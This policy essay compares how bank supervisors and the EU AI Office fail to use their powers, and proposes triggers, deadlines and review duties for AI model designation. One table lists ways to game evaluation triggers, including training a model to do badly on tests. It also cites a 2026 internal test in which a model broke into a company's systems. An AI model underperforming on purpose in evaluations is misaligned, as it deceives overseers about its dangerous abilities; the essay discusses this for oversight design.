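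Edge and Liang offer better evidence that low risk is not the whole explanation. After allowing for credit growth, other economic conditions and the severity of bank losses in the 2008 crisis, they found that countries whose financial stability committees had the strongest powers and procedures were about three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest committees. If authorities were responding only to risk, the committee's design should not matter this much. Edge and Liang do not judge which countries made the right choice, so the strong committees could have been too eager. But those committees' decisions also followed credit growth more closely, as we would expect of well-aimed policy.

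The threat of using a power may also be enough to change firms' behaviour. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, said in 2019 that a benefit of designation was that "it encouraged all these companies to de-risk". GE Capital, for example, sold $272 billion of its assets and cut its short-term borrowing by 86% before the council lifted its designation.

However, GE Capital made these changes after the council had announced its designation, so they show what using the power can achieve, not that an unused power deters companies. Prudential was larger when it left the list than when it joined. The largest nonbank companies have generally grown since 2018, and the threat of designation, which the council has not carried out since 2014, is unlikely to worry them much.

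The Congressional Research Service gives two less flattering explanations for the empty list. The council's members may not believe that designation reduces risk, or the power may have proved politically impossible to sustain. It finds some support for the political explanation, because the council had designated only four companies, mostly insurers, and each could complain of being singled out. The council designated no securities firms, even though they had been at the center of the 2008 crisis.

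Public records may also make abuse and disuse look closer in frequency than they are. Suppose ten models are dangerous, and an authority designates four of them and one that is safe. It has made one mistake by acting and six by not acting. The provider of the safe model sues. Of the six dangerous models left undesignated, one causes a disaster within ten years and the others happen to do no harm. A historian would find one lawsuit and one disaster, and might conclude that the authority erred as often by acting as by not acting.

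The evidence can also err in the opposite direction and overstate disuse relative to abuse. An inquiry after a disaster looks for missed warnings and usually finds some, while a company that gave in to informal pressure may never complain. Lawsuits and disasters are therefore poor measures of how often each failure occurs.

### What happens if nobody decides

An official's caution can produce too much regulation or too little, depending on what the law allows before the official acts. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so if officials delay, the medicine stays off the market. An AI model can go on sale in the EU without the Commission's approval, so if officials delay designating it, the model stays on sale without the extra duties that designation would bring.

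Suppose critics blame an official twice as much for a harmful action as for a harmful omission. Where products are on sale unless the official restricts them, the official restricts a product only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be dangerous. Where products need approval, a harmful approval brings double the blame, so the official blocks any product that is more than one-third likely to be dangerous. With the same evidence, the same official would leave a product with a 50% chance of being dangerous on sale under the first law but block it under the second.

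Delaying the approval of medicines has sometimes protected people. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more evidence, and doctors abroad then found that it caused severe birth defects. But delay also harms patients whom a good drug would have helped, and they seldom learn that an earlier decision would have made a difference. Critics of drug regulation therefore tend to complain of too much caution, while critics of bank supervision complain of too little. Both may be describing officials who avoid the decision that could be traced to them.

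The AI Act sets a different default on each side of its compute threshold. The prediction of disuse applies mainly below the threshold, where providers have no extra duties for a model unless an official acts. Above it, a reluctant official might err by refusing exceptions to providers who deserve them.

Keeping the capital buffer above zero changes the default in a similar way, because banks keep the extra capital if officials do nothing. An authority that used to need evidence of a boom before imposing any buffer now needs a reason to remove it.

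### A common failure may still be the cheaper one

Suppose that over ten years an authority wrongly fails to designate nine models and wrongly designates one. If each of the nine has a 1% chance of causing €1 billion of harm, the expected harm from the nine omissions is €90 million.

| Cost of one wrongful designation | Chance that a neglected model causes the harm | Expected cost of nine omissions | More costly failure |
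|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million in testing, reports and legal fees | 1% | €90 million | Disuse |
| €500 million in lost business | 1% | €90 million | Abuse |
| €500 million in lost business | 10% | €900 million | Disuse |

Disuse is nine times as common as abuse in every row, but whether it is worse depends on what the power does to a company and how dangerous the neglected models are. The first row resembles designation under the AI Act, while the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic is closer to the rows with large losses. A legislature can therefore tolerate more mistaken use of a mild power than of a severe one.

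The figures leave out two harms that are hard to estimate. An official who uses a risk power to punish a critic may silence other companies that were never targets, and that harm will not appear in anyone's accounts. In the worst case, a dangerous AI model could cause far more than €1 billion in damage. Nobody has a reliable probability for such an event, and even a very small probability could outweigh everything else in the table.

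### Ministers, foreigners and recent disasters

Edge and Liang estimated that a country had about a 45% to 50% chance of using the capital buffer if a finance ministry or a financial stability committee could set it, or if such a committee formally advised on it. That was about three times the chance when a bank regulator decided. This finding does not fit well with the common view that regulators need protection from politicians to act. Edge and Liang suggest that the difference arises because bank regulators are used to examining individual banks, whereas a ministry or committee with a new task has to set up a process for reviewing the whole system.

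Committees with fewer members were also more likely to use the buffer, and those with four or more agencies were less likely to use it than a single agency acting alone. Stronger committees did not set higher permanent capital surcharges for the most important banks. International standards largely fix how those surcharges work, so the decision-maker had less influence over them.

A political decision-maker may be less likely to leave a power unused but more likely to abuse it, as the Pentagon's hurried designation of Anthropic suggests. Political control can also make the use of a power depend on who wins elections. The Treasury secretary can veto any designation by the US council, whose guidance has changed direction with each of the last three administrations. Like the more active bodies, the European Commission has political leadership and sole authority over designation. It also deals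 with governments and companies on many other matters, any of which could give it a reason to wait or to punish.

A company's nationality probably also matters. A foreign company has fewer employees and voters in the regulator's territory, so its lobby is weaker and an official who wants to protect local competitors can target it more easily. But its home government may be powerful and may threaten trade retaliation. Indirect evidence from banking suggests that regulators are more lenient close to home, since US state examiners rated banks more generously than federal examiners did. The Commission might therefore be slower to designate a European model than a comparable foreign one. Designating only foreign models would look like protectionism even if each decision was sound.

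A recent disaster weakens the case for expecting disuse, because people can picture the harm and will ask who allowed it. The US council made all four of its nonbank designations within about six years of the 2008 crisis. In Edge and Liang's study, the severity of a country's bank losses in that crisis also helped explain whether it used the capital buffer. Officials are more likely to overreach soon after a disaster, when evidence is still poor and waiting looks negligent. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so it may be more active in its first years than it will be once memory of the attack fades.

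## Rules that oblige the authority to act

A mandatory trigger is a measurable condition that legally obliges an authority to act, even if it has lost interest as a disaster fades from memory. The best-documented example is prompt corrective action, which Congress created in 1991 in response to the forbearance of the savings-and-loan crisis. The steps it requires depend on a bank's capital. The banking crisis that began in 2007 tested it severely.

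### The five capital categories

The statute, section 1831o of govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, sorts insured banks into five categories and lets the agencies set most of the boundaries. The table shows the OCC's current ratios for national banks, from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
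| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

The first three ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets and differ in what counts as capital. Common equity is the strictest measure, while total capital also includes some long-term debt and reserves for bad loans. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by average total assets, without weighting them for risk. A bank must meet every ratio to count as well or adequately capitalized.

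The consequences become more severe at each level:

- No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized.
- An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and the agency should decide on the plan within 60 days. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the agency accepts the plan, the bank may not grow, and it generally may not open branches or enter new lines of business.
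- When a bank is significantly undercapitalized, or has failed to submit or carry out a plan, the agency must take at least one step from a list. The law presumes that it will make the bank sell shares or merge, limit its dealings with affiliates and cap the interest it pays on deposits. Senior executives may not receive bonuses or raises without approval.
- When a bank is critically undercapitalized, the agency must put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days.

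The 90-day limit has exceptions. The agency may take a different action if the FDIC agrees and the agency documents why this would serve the insurance fund better. That decision expires after another 90 days unless the agency renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the agency must appoint a receiver. Even then, the bank can stay open if it is solvent, is following its plan, has sustainable earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that they do not expect it to fail.

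Forbearance thus remains possible, but officials have to put it in writing, renew it and persuade the insurer that would bear the loss.

### One bank's way down

Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets, $930 million in debts and $70 million in capital, all of it common equity. Its risk-weighted assets are $700 million. It then records a series of losses on construction loans, which count in full toward risk-weighted assets.

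| End of | New loss ($m) | Capital left ($m) | Capital / risk-weighted assets | Capital / total assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | | 70 | 10.0% | 7.0% | Well capitalized |
| March | 12 | 58 | 8.4% | 5.9% | Adequately capitalized |
| June | 10 | 48 | 7.1% | 4.9% | Undercapitalized |
| September | 12 | 36 | 5.4% | 3.7% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| December | 18 | 18 | 2.8% | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalized |

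The deadlines run from June 30, so the bank has until mid-August to submit its plan, and the agency has until mid-October to respond. By then the bank has dropped another category, and the plan is out of date. The agency then has from the end of December until March 31 to close the bank. If the agency invokes the exceptions and the FDIC keeps agreeing, the bank could stay open until about the end of that year.

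If the agency closes the bank promptly, the bank is still solvent on paper, with assets of $948 million and debts of $930 million. But if the assets sell for 80% of their recorded value, they bring in $758 million. Creditors and the insurer then lose a total of $172 million, or 18% of the bank's recorded assets, even though the agency has done all that the law requires.

Closing the bank in September might not have helped much. If the loans were already worth that little, the bank had already incurred the loss but not recorded it.

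### What happened after 2007

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined how the system performed from January 2006 to September 2010. In that period 569 banks became undercapitalized or worse, and 270 of them failed, each at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without reaching a trigger.

The median loss was 27.7% of assets for the failed banks that had reached a trigger and 29.1% for those that had not. After allowing for the banks' condition before failure, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

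This comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any that recovered because of the rules. But few banks clearly recovered. Of the 299 banks that reached a trigger and had not failed by September 2010, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and in reasonable health.

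The triggers came late because capital is one of the last measures of a bank's health to deteriorate. A borrower misses payments, the bank eventually recognizes a loss, and only then does its capital fall. In early 2008, bad loans and repossessed property made up 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.3% at healthy ones. Banks could also deteriorate quickly once losses appeared. Nearly half of the failed banks spent two quarters or less in the undercapitalized range, and 40% of those that reached a trigger skipped the first level.

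Supervisors could have used their other powers sooner. Among 252 failed banks, more than 80% had been on a watch list in the two years before failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until their last six months. That share fell to about 22% for later failures. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve objected that GAO's study covered an exceptionally bad period, when troubled banks could hardly raise capital. GAO replied, reasonably, that such periods test the system.

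Regulators also described benefits that do not appear in loss figures. State officials under pressure to spare a local bank could point to the law. The 90-day period gave the FDIC time to find buyers, who made higher bids when they could inspect the bank first. Banks also held extra capital to stay clear of the triggers. But the rules had less effect on the largest banks, some of which received government aid before the triggers could apply.

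### Before and after the 1991 law

The law led regulators to close failing banks earlier. Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015), in *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, compared the commercial bank failures of 1986 to 1992 with those of 2007 to 2013. In the earlier period, the average failing bank had recorded capital of about −1.5% of assets in its last quarter. In the later period, the figure was about 1.5%, close to the 2% at which the 90-day limit begins. Regulators had largely stopped letting banks operate for long with negative capital on their books.

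Losses still rose, from about 14% of failed banks' assets to about 24%, and neither the banks' balance sheets nor local economic conditions explained the increase. Balla and colleagues argue that the triggers were bound to fall short because a failed bank's assets typically fetch only 75% to 85% of their recorded value in a crisis. Closing a bank when its capital is 2% instead of −1.5% adds only 3.5 percentage points to cover a gap of 15 to 25 points.

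The reforms look better when judged by how many banks failed. Balla, Fessenden and colleagues (2015), in *Did Banking Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, summarize an exercise that estimated how each of two generations of small and midsize banks would have fared under the other's economic shocks. The banks of 1985 had a failure rate of 5.6%, which would have been 11.6% under the conditions of 2007 to 2013. The banks of 2006 had a failure rate of 4.6%, which would have been 1.4% under the milder conditions of the 1980s. Average capital rose from 8.5% to 11% between the two generations, partly because of the 1991 law and partly because of international capital standards introduced around the same time. The exercise cannot separate the effects of the law and the standards, or remove the effect of the bailouts of 2008 and 2009.

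This record is mixed evidence for mandatory triggers. Officials mostly obeyed the closure rule, which suggests that a legal duty can overcome the reluctance to act. But the duty took effect only when a bank's books showed a loss, and bankers and examiners still influenced how soon that happened. Research on rotating examiners also suggests that timing depends on the examiner, since failing banks closed sooner under federal examiners even though the same triggers applied to every bank.

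### The bank that never reached a trigger

Silicon Valley Bank met every capital ratio until depositors ran, because the ratios excluded losses on its held-to-maturity bonds. At the end of 2022, counting those losses in full would have left about $0.3 billion of capital on roughly $200 billion in assets, far below the 2% threshold. The bank's unrealized losses had exceeded its capital in September. A trigger that counted them would have started the 90-day period by the end of that month, and the period would have ended more than two months before the run.

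The case for ignoring such losses assumes that depositors stay, which was doubtful at a bank with so few insured deposits. If they do stay, the bank can keep the bonds until they mature, when the losses disappear, and it earns more from low-interest deposits when interest rates rise. A more serious worry is that the trigger itself might have started the run, because depositors who learned that the bank was critically undercapitalized would probably not have waited 90 days. This is a good reason to attach mild duties, such as a freeze on growth, to earlier levels, so that reaching the final level seldom surprises depositors.

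Supervisors were supposed to use their judgment where the capital rules fell short. The law allows them to treat a bank as one capital category lower if they find it in an unsafe condition. Under the eCFR, an uncorrected poor grade for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity is also sufficient at national banks. The list omits sensitivity to market risk, the grade that covers interest rates. But supervisors are not required to use this power, and they cannot use it to classify a bank as critically undercapitalized.

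Supervisors' judgment had much the same gap as the rule. Granja and Gopalan (2025), in *How (In)active was Bank Supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, studied confidential grades from about 7,000 examinations. They found that from the second quarter of 2022, supervisors were more likely to downgrade banks with large losses on bonds that accounting rules required the banks to carry at market value. Equivalent losses on held-to-maturity bonds did not make a downgrade more likely until after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Heavy reliance on uninsured deposits did not make a downgrade more likely either.

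Downgrading more banks might not have achieved much. After a downgrade, a bank's long-term securities fell by about one percentage point as a share of its portfolio, from an average of 21.5%. Granja and Gopalan roughly estimate that earlier downgrades would have prevented about $9 billion in losses, or 1% of the core capital of the banks concerned. A rule triggered by interest-rate risk would therefore have to require more than a downgrade, for example that the bank raise new capital or sell bonds.

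### Triggers that do not depend on capital

Congress tried to create such triggers in 1991. A companion section of the law required regulators to set standards for asset quality and earnings, and at first these had to be numerical. In 1994 Congress made the section much more flexible, and GAO concluded that regulators had about as much discretion as before 1991. During the 1990s regulators tried to account for concentrated lending in the capital rules, but could not find a reliable way to measure it.

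In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. The FDIC replied that triggers not based on capital "appear to have greater risk of unintended consequences". The agencies began discussing the idea in January 2013. By June 2015 they had raised the capital ratios but had not adopted any other trigger, as GAO recorded when it closed the recommendation. The OCC's categories still depend only on capital.

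The history of Silicon Valley Bank gives an idea of how early other triggers might have worked:

- *Growth.* The bank's assets grew by more than half in the year to June 2021. A rule that required a special examination after such growth would have applied at least 20 months before the failure.
- *Liquidity.* A duty to respond when a bank fails its own stress test would have applied from July 2022, about eight months before the end.
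- *Interest-rate risk.* A limit on unrealized losses, set at half of capital for instance, would have applied by September 2022 at the latest.

These examples benefit from hindsight, since anyone who knows how a bank failed can design a trigger to catch it. Such a trigger may miss a bank that fails for different reasons. For example, GAO tested a statistical model on the 2008 crisis, using bad loans, earnings, concentrated lending and unstable funding as well as capital. For banks that later failed without reaching a capital trigger, the model estimated in early 2008 a 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. But it treated large holdings of securities as a sign of safety, because a bank can usually sell them quickly, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's losses came from those holdings.

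False alarms are a further objection. Suppose 160 of 8,000 banks will fail within a year, and a trigger catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 520 banks, of which 392 are healthy. In a calm year with only eight failures, the same trigger would flag about 400 healthy banks and six or seven that fail. These results would not justify closing the flagged banks, but an extra examination might still be worth its cost.

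Banks would also adapt to such rules, which would do the most harm where a bank could improve the measured figure without changing its risk. Banks already bunch below the $100 billion threshold. A bank with a limit on losses could classify more of its bonds in a category the limit did not cover. A bank with a limit on uninsured deposits could place part of each customer's money with other banks so that insurance covered all of it, which would reduce the risk of a run.

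Regulators can manipulate a trigger too, by changing how capital is measured, as the thrift regulators did in the 1980s. To guard against a repeat, Congress wrote part of the last trigger, the critical capital level, into the statute. The agencies may set that level above 2% of assets but not below it, and they set it at 2%.

The agencies have more freedom above that floor. In April 2026 they lowered the optional capital ratio for community banks from 9% to 8%, the lowest the law allows, and extended the time a bank may fall short of it from two quarters to four (FDIC's *Agencies Finalize Changes to Community Bank Leverage Ratio* (2026)). A bank that opts in and meets this ratio counts as well capitalized under prompt corrective action (OCC 2026). The change is much less alarming than those of the 1980s, because 8% is still well above the ordinary leverage requirement of 5%, but it shows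 that agencies can move a trigger without asking Congress.

### Possible triggers for AI models

The AI Act's compute threshold triggers a duty for the provider, but no comparable rule obliges the Commission to examine or designate a model below the threshold.

Compute gives earlier warning than bank capital because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas capital falls only after the damage. But compute measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Other triggers would be more directly related to the danger but harder to measure.

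| Trigger | Who measures it | How someone could manipulate it | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, with cloud and chip records as a possible check | Stop just below the threshold, or leave some training out of the count | Quickly, as better methods achieve more with less compute |
| Evaluation results | The developer, the authority or outside researchers | Choose easy tests, withhold tools, or train the model to do badly on the test | Very quickly for a fixed score, more slowly for a concrete harmful task |
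| Serious incidents | Usually the developer or the victim | Monitor less, or classify the incident as minor | Slowly, because harm remains harm |
| Number of users | The developer, or the platforms that offer the model | Sell through resellers, or count a whole company as one user | Moderately, as ordinary products gain more users |

*Evaluation results* are the most direct evidence of a dangerous ability. A high score on a difficult task is strong evidence that the model has the ability, unless it saw the answers in training, whereas a low score may mean only that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. A trigger should therefore apply when any credible tester gets a dangerous result, even if the developer found nothing in its own tests.

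The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of such a result, because an internal test at OpenAI demonstrated a dangerous ability by breaking into a real company's systems. A break-in of this kind will still be a meaningful standard when today's benchmark scores have lost their value. But the developer controlled most of the evidence, and the test took place at a stage of development that the Act may not cover. A trigger based on evaluations would have to settle both points in advance by stating which tests count and from what stage of development.

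*Serious incidents*, like bank capital, trigger action only after some of the harm has occurred. Reporting them is also the easiest to discourage. If reporting an incident automatically brings extra duties, a company that monitors its models carefully will bear more of those duties than one that does not. The law could reduce this problem by penalizing concealment more heavily than the incident itself and by counting reports from victims. Near misses should probably lead to an investigation instead of a designation, so that companies have less reason to hide them.

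*The number of users* indicates how far a fault could spread, but not whether there is one. A popular translation tool may have millions of harmless users, while a single person with a capable hacking model could do great damage. Nobody can reliably count the users of a model that anyone can download and run privately. User numbers are more useful for deciding which models to check first.

No measure in the table is as standardized as a bank's quarterly report, and even those reports failed to show many losses in time. It would therefore be risky to base a designation on any one measure. The better lesson from prompt corrective action is to match each step to the strength of the evidence. A crude but easily measured trigger could oblige the AI Office to test a model, and a test result showing that the model is dangerous could then oblige the Office to designate it.

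Suppose the AI Office had to test every model trained with more than 10^24 operations within three months of release. The hypothetical model that used 7.8 × 10^24 operations, released in January, would have had an official test by April. If 40 models a year passed the lower threshold and each test took two people one month, testing would need about seven full-time staff, or nearly a fifth of the 36-person unit. This workload would be considerable but predictable. Developers could also stop just below the new threshold, though a model with a tenth of the compute is less likely to match the best ones.

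Keeping such a trigger accurate would be harder than in banking. Congress could write a 2% capital threshold into statute because a low capital ratio means much the same from one decade to the next. A compute figure or a test score may be out of date within a year or two, so someone must be able to change it quickly. In the EU, the Commission already has this power over the compute threshold. An authority with this power could avoid its duty to act by raising the threshold or by leaving an obsolete one in place.

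## Deadlines, duties to explain and outside alerts

Some remedies leave the decision with officials but make it harder to delay it without giving a reason. Bank supervisors have tried several, but seldom for long enough to show clear results.

### Deadlines for uncorrected findings

An escalation deadline sets a date by which a bank must fix a problem its supervisor has found. If the bank misses the date, the supervisor must take a stronger step or justify not doing so. Examiners do not have to show that the bank's condition has worsened.

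The FDIC adopted a weak version in August 2023, five months after the failure of Signature Bank, a New York bank with about $110 billion in assets. The FDIC has two levels of finding, the ordinary "supervisory recommendation" and the more serious "matter requiring board attention". If a bank has not corrected a finding by the next examination cycle, the examiner must consider escalating it, either from the first level to the second or from the second to enforcement. An examiner who decides not to escalate must explain why in writing to regional managers, who make the final decision.

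In 2018 the FDIC told Signature to improve its liquidity stress tests and its plan for raising emergency cash. The bank had still not done so when it failed in March 2023. According to GAO, the new rule would have required examiners to consider escalation as early as 2019, when they lowered the bank's liquidity grade from 2 to 3 and issued 18 more recommendations on liquidity. The FDIC took no enforcement action until the day before the bank failed.

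However, supervisors can meet a duty to consider escalation without escalating. Examiners could have written each year that Signature was making progress, and managers could have agreed. FDIC officials said they would make escalation the expected step, but in November 2024 GAO still described a duty to consider it.

The Federal Reserve gives its examiners ten factors to weigh, including the number and seriousness of open findings, but sets no threshold for either. Its officials argued that fixed criteria would leave examiners little room to respond to new kinds of risk. GAO cited a report in which the Bank for International Settlements says that rules can set a minimum while supervisors keep the discretion to go further. That is a good answer to the officials, but GAO may be wrong to blame vague wording for much of the delay, because Silicon Valley Bank's examiners generally told it that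 the procedures were clear and easy to apply.

The agencies have done little about GAO's recommendations of 2024.

| Recommendation | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Congress should consider requiring triggers other than capital | No action by February 2026 |
| The Federal Reserve should set clear, measurable criteria for escalation | Open. Staff were still evaluating the procedures in August 2026 |
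| The Federal Reserve should decide whether to issue enforceable standards on governance and risk management | Open. It was assessing options in May 2025 |
| The Federal Reserve should finish its early-intervention rule | Open |
| The FDIC should track all supervisory recommendations centrally | Done by August 2025 |
| FDIC managers should consult large-bank examiners before changing their findings | Open, though the FDIC generally agreed |
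| The FDIC should consider rotating the managers who handle large banks | Open. The FDIC disagreed |

The tracking system matters because headquarters could not previously see which recommendations were overdue. It is also the only item on the list that does not limit anyone's discretion.

### The OCC's three-year presumption

The OCC went further than the FDIC for a time. In May 2023 it added an appendix on "persistent weaknesses" to its enforcement manual. The appendix set a "presumption in favor of additional and increasingly severe action(s)" against banks with prolonged deficiencies, as quoted by Sullivan & Cromwell. Signs of persistent weakness included an overall or management grade of 3 or worse for more than three years, and failure to make all the corrections in a formal order on time. The consequences could include limits on growth and forced sales of businesses (OCC, 2023).

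Such a rule would have affected a minority of cases. Of the 6,775 findings the OCC issued between January 2018 and May 2023, GAO estimated that banks resolved 72% within two years, while about 16% stayed open for more than three. In a small sample of banks, GAO found no case in which the OCC failed to act when its criteria called for escalation. The sample was not representative, and the criteria left room for judgment.

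In August 2026 the OCC deleted the appendix, and with it the presumption about what should happen to a bank that does not improve. Under the new policy, the OCC generally gives a bank a chance to fix a problem before it takes enforcement action, and another chance before it takes harsher action, though it reserves the right to act at any time (OCC, 2026). The revised manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (OCC, 2026), keeps the target of proposing an action within 180 days of the start of the examination that justified it. In the manual, the OCC also promises to escalate faster against large banks.

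A deadline also applies only once an examiner issues a finding. Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, and Enforcement Framework* (2026) predicts that new findings will fall significantly under the two agencies' narrower definition. Examiners who make only an observation may not formally track whether the bank responds. Some of the FDIC's 2018 recommendations to Signature might now count as observations and so carry no deadline.

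Strict deadlines can make supervisory inaction worse. An examiner who knows that a finding will escalate automatically may not issue it, or may accept a superficial fix to close it. Some genuine fixes also take years. OCC examiners told GAO that problems that involve technology or affect a whole bank take longer to fix. Deadlines should therefore allow extensions, with approval from someone other than the examiner.

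### Act or explain

An act-or-explain duty requires an authority to follow a recommendation or explain why it has not. The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the EU's financial system as a whole but cannot give orders to national authorities. If it recommends a measure, they must take it or provide "adequate justification for any inaction". If the board finds the justification inadequate, it informs the authority, the Council of the EU and, where relevant, the EU supervisory agency for that sector. Schammo thinks this gives the recommendations "some teeth".

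This process can be slow. The board was created partly to make national authorities act sooner, but it took almost three years to move from warnings to recommendations on housing risk. In November 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets, but a warning carries no duty to act or explain. In September 2019 it sent six of them recommendations, which carry that duty.

Schammo describes a stricter version proposed by the economist Charles Goodhart. The authority would publish a set of indicators in advance. When one crossed its limit, the authority would have to use its powers or explain publicly why no action was needed, even if nobody had sent it a recommendation. Keller gives a reason to want such a record. Although a financial crisis shows that the authority failed, outsiders can't conclude from a quiet year that it succeeded, so they need another way to judge its decisions.

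When a duty to explain fails, it is usually because the explanations are empty. An authority can, with almost no effort, write every year that it "continues to monitor the situation". The duty works better if someone can reject such a vague explanation.

### A second authority that can step in

The FDIC insures deposits, so it has a financial reason to act when a bank's main supervisor does not. US law lets it examine any insured bank and recommend enforcement action to that supervisor. If the supervisor does not act or offer an acceptable plan within 60 days, the FDIC's board can vote to take the action itself, provided the bank's condition or practices meet a legal test.

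This power did not speed up action at Washington Mutual. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC reported in 2010 that the thrift's main supervisor, the OTS, had resisted giving FDIC examiners full access. An agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to show that the thrift posed a heightened risk before examining it, but the FDIC needed the examination to judge that risk. The FDIC tried to persuade the OTS to lower the thrift's grade instead of using its own backup enforcement power. The agencies revised the agreement in 2010 to make access easier.

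The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar power in countries in the EU's banking union. It can set higher capital buffers than a national authority has chosen, but not lower ones. It holds that it can also set a buffer where the national authority has set none. If a national authority wants to tighten a requirement, the ECB can object but cannot prevent it. The stricter authority therefore prevails, which Schammo describes as "a sort of 'action bias' perhaps".

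Schammo doubts that the central bank's backup power makes national authorities any more willing to act. An authority under pressure at home may prefer to let the central bank make the unpopular decision and take the blame. The backup power could then reinforce the inaction it was supposed to prevent. Schammo makes this argument cautiously, because national authorities still have the main responsibility and would face most of the criticism after a crisis.

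The central bank has a stronger power over individual small banks, because it can take over supervising them from the national supervisor. Losing a bank embarrasses the supervisor and reduces its role, so the threat gives it a reason to do the job properly. A backup power is more likely to change the first authority's behavior if that authority loses something in this way when the power is used, and if the second authority can get information without the first one's permission.

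### Compulsory reviews after a failure

When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, US law requires the inspector general of the bank's main federal supervisor to report within six months on why the loss occurred and how to prevent another. The inspector general's review of Silicon Valley Bank was one such report. Officials who delay a decision know that someone outside their chain of command will read the file if the bank fails.

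These reviews address missed dangers but not needless interventions, or careless decisions to wait that turned out well. Officials who expect such a review have more reason to fear missing a danger but no more reason to fear overreach. A review of randomly chosen warnings, including those about banks that recovered, would cover all these mistakes and show how often waiting was right. GAO's 2024 study was a step in this direction because most of the 60 institutions it sampled had not failed, but GAO did not choose them at random.

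Inspectors general and GAO can only recommend changes, and regulators can decline them, as they did with GAO's 2011 proposal for new triggers.

### Staff and dissent

Deadlines and backup powers are of little use without enough examiners. According to JD Supra, the FDIC said it could not staff a dedicated team for Signature because its New York office was persistently short of examiners. It completed some targeted reviews late and did not complete others. The shortage occurred even though the FDIC's funding is protected, coming from levies on banks rather than from Congress. A legislature that wants timely supervision may also have to require a minimum number of staff or examinations.

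Managers may also remove examiners' findings from the report. GAO interviewed FDIC staff about four institutions. For two of them, examiners said managers had deleted or substantially changed findings without the examiners' input. One lead examiner learned only from the final report that findings were missing. These accounts come from a few people, but they concern the stage at which inaction is easiest to hide, because the bank never learns what the examiners proposed.

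For large banks, the OCC requires an explanation in the file whenever the final letter omits a finding that an examiner proposed. The Federal Reserve's regional banks also have procedures for recording disagreements. Such records can also expose overreach. At one institution, FDIC examiners said that management had added a violation to the report without supporting evidence in the file.

Rotating staff is more controversial. The OCC and the Federal Reserve move people in key supervisory roles every five years to keep them from becoming too close to one bank. The FDIC does not require this of the case managers who coordinate its dealings with large banks. It argues that case managers themselves help keep examiners from becoming too close to a bank. GAO replied that case managers face the same risk, and some of the examiners it interviewed described informal meetings between case managers and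 banks that may have been inappropriate.

### Which safeguards the AI Act already has

Some of these safeguards already exist in EU law, and the Commission could add others without new legislation. The Commission itself adopted the 2025 regulation on the scientific panel, after a vote by a committee of member states, and can amend it the same way. But changing the AI Act requires the European Parliament and the Council to agree.

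| Safeguard | In force now? | How to introduce or strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| A time limit for answering a qualified alert | Yes, two weeks, but a request for more information restarts it | Amend the 2025 regulation |
| Published reasons for declining to designate | No | The AI Office could start voluntarily. The 2025 regulation could probably require it after an alert, but a general duty needs a change to the Act |
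| Alerts that the panel sends without being asked | Yes | Amend the 2025 regulation to pay for this work and require fewer votes |
| Periodic review of models just below the compute threshold | No | The AI Office could start voluntarily. A duty needs a change to the Act |
| A second authority able to designate | No | Change the Act, which gives the Commission exclusive power |
| An independent review after a serious incident | No | The Commission could order one. A duty needs a change to the Act |

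A request for information should pause the two-week time limit instead of restarting it. In the earlier example of a model just below the threshold, the AI Office asked for details three days before its deadline and received them on July 10. With a pause, it would have had to decide by July 13 instead of July 24. More importantly, it could no longer postpone the decision indefinitely by making repeated requests.

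The longer delay in that example came after October, when official tests had confirmed the danger but no deadline applied. A duty to decide on designation within 30 days of such a result would supply one, though it would probably require amending the Act. The law should also state what happens if the office misses a deadline. Letting the alert expire would reward delay, so an overdue alert could instead go to the commissioner in charge and to the AI Board.

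Requiring the office to give reasons for declining to act on an alert would help more than shortening the two-week deadline, because a busy team may close an alert without explanation just to meet it. A useful statement would name the criteria the office considered, the evidence it lacked and the date it would look again. Some of this could reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so the office could give the full version to the panel and the AI Board and publish a summary.

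*The panel's own alerts.* The panel can already send alerts on its own initiative, which might be the power reformers most want to give it. But members who investigate on their own initiative are not paid for that work, and they then need a majority of the panel to send an alert. Lowering the requirement to a third of the 60 members would reduce the votes needed from 31 to 20. The panel would probably send more weak alerts, and each would take up some of the AI Office's time, but an alert by itself imposes no duties on the provider.

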